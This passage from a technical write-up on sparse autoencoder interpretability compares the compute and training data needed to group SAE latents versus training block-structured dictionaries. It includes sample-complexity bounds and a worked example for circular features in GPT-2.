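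Grouping also requires running the network on text, to collect firing statistics, so the difference in compute depends mostly on the number of tokens. If 100 million tokens are enough for the statistics, grouping needs a fifth of the text used to train SASA for Mistral. The saving is smaller for rare latents, which need more text because pairs of them have few chances to fire together.

Storing activations can reduce the compute needed for both routes. If running the network takes 25 times as long as training a dictionary, training a second dictionary on the same activations adds about 4% to the total time. Fel and colleagues trained all 288 of their DINOv3 featurizers on a shared set of stored activations. One run of the network can also supply activations for several layers. Storage then becomes the constraint, since 500 million Mistral activations take up about four terabytes at two bytes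 per number.

Few measured running times are available. Dalili and Mahdavi used one A100 GPU for each training run and give the ratio of 25, but no total in hours. Fel and colleagues report no running times, but they say in their post about the method that regrouping an SAE's latents takes an Ising model and "extra compute", without giving a figure. The arithmetic suggests that grouping takes less compute when a good SAE already exists, and that the two routes take about the same amount when a researcher also has to train the SAE.

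### How many examples a feature needs

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that blocks could also save data. If an SAE splits a feature among N latents and only one fires at a time, every latent needs examples from its own part of the feature. To give each of them at least one example with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples n must satisfy

n ≥ (N − 1) ln[N(1 − δ)/δ]

A block instead has to learn one subspace from all the examples together. For a feature with dᵢ dimensions and radius t, they prove that the main directions of variation in the sample give the subspace to within an error ε, with probability 1 − δ, if

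n ≥ 128 dᵢ² ln(2d/δ) t²/ε²

The number of latents needed for splitting grows as (t/ε)^(dᵢ − 1), so it far exceeds the number of examples in the second formula once the feature's dimension is high enough.

For a circle, the formulas don't show which method needs fewer examples, because one gives a minimum for splitting and the other gives an amount that is certain to be enough for a subspace. With an error of a tenth of the radius, 95% confidence and GPT-2's 768 dimensions, 16 latents that may fire with either sign need at least 86 examples, while the amount for a subspace is about 529,000. The second figure is extremely loose, because the theorem assumes that each example contains only the feature, with no noise, and any two such points on the circle that don't lie on one line through the centre determine its plane exactly.

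The formulas therefore don't show how much training data blocks save in practice. Real examples contain many other features, and a block first has to learn to fire on the right ones. The ordinary SAE may also avoid splitting, in which case the first formula doesn't apply. Any saving should matter most for rare features. A curved feature that appears on one token in 1,000 occurs 300,000 times in the 300 million tokens used for GPT-2, which is plenty for 16 latents. One that appears on one token in ten million occurs about 30 times, which is too few to reliably give each of the 16 latents an example.
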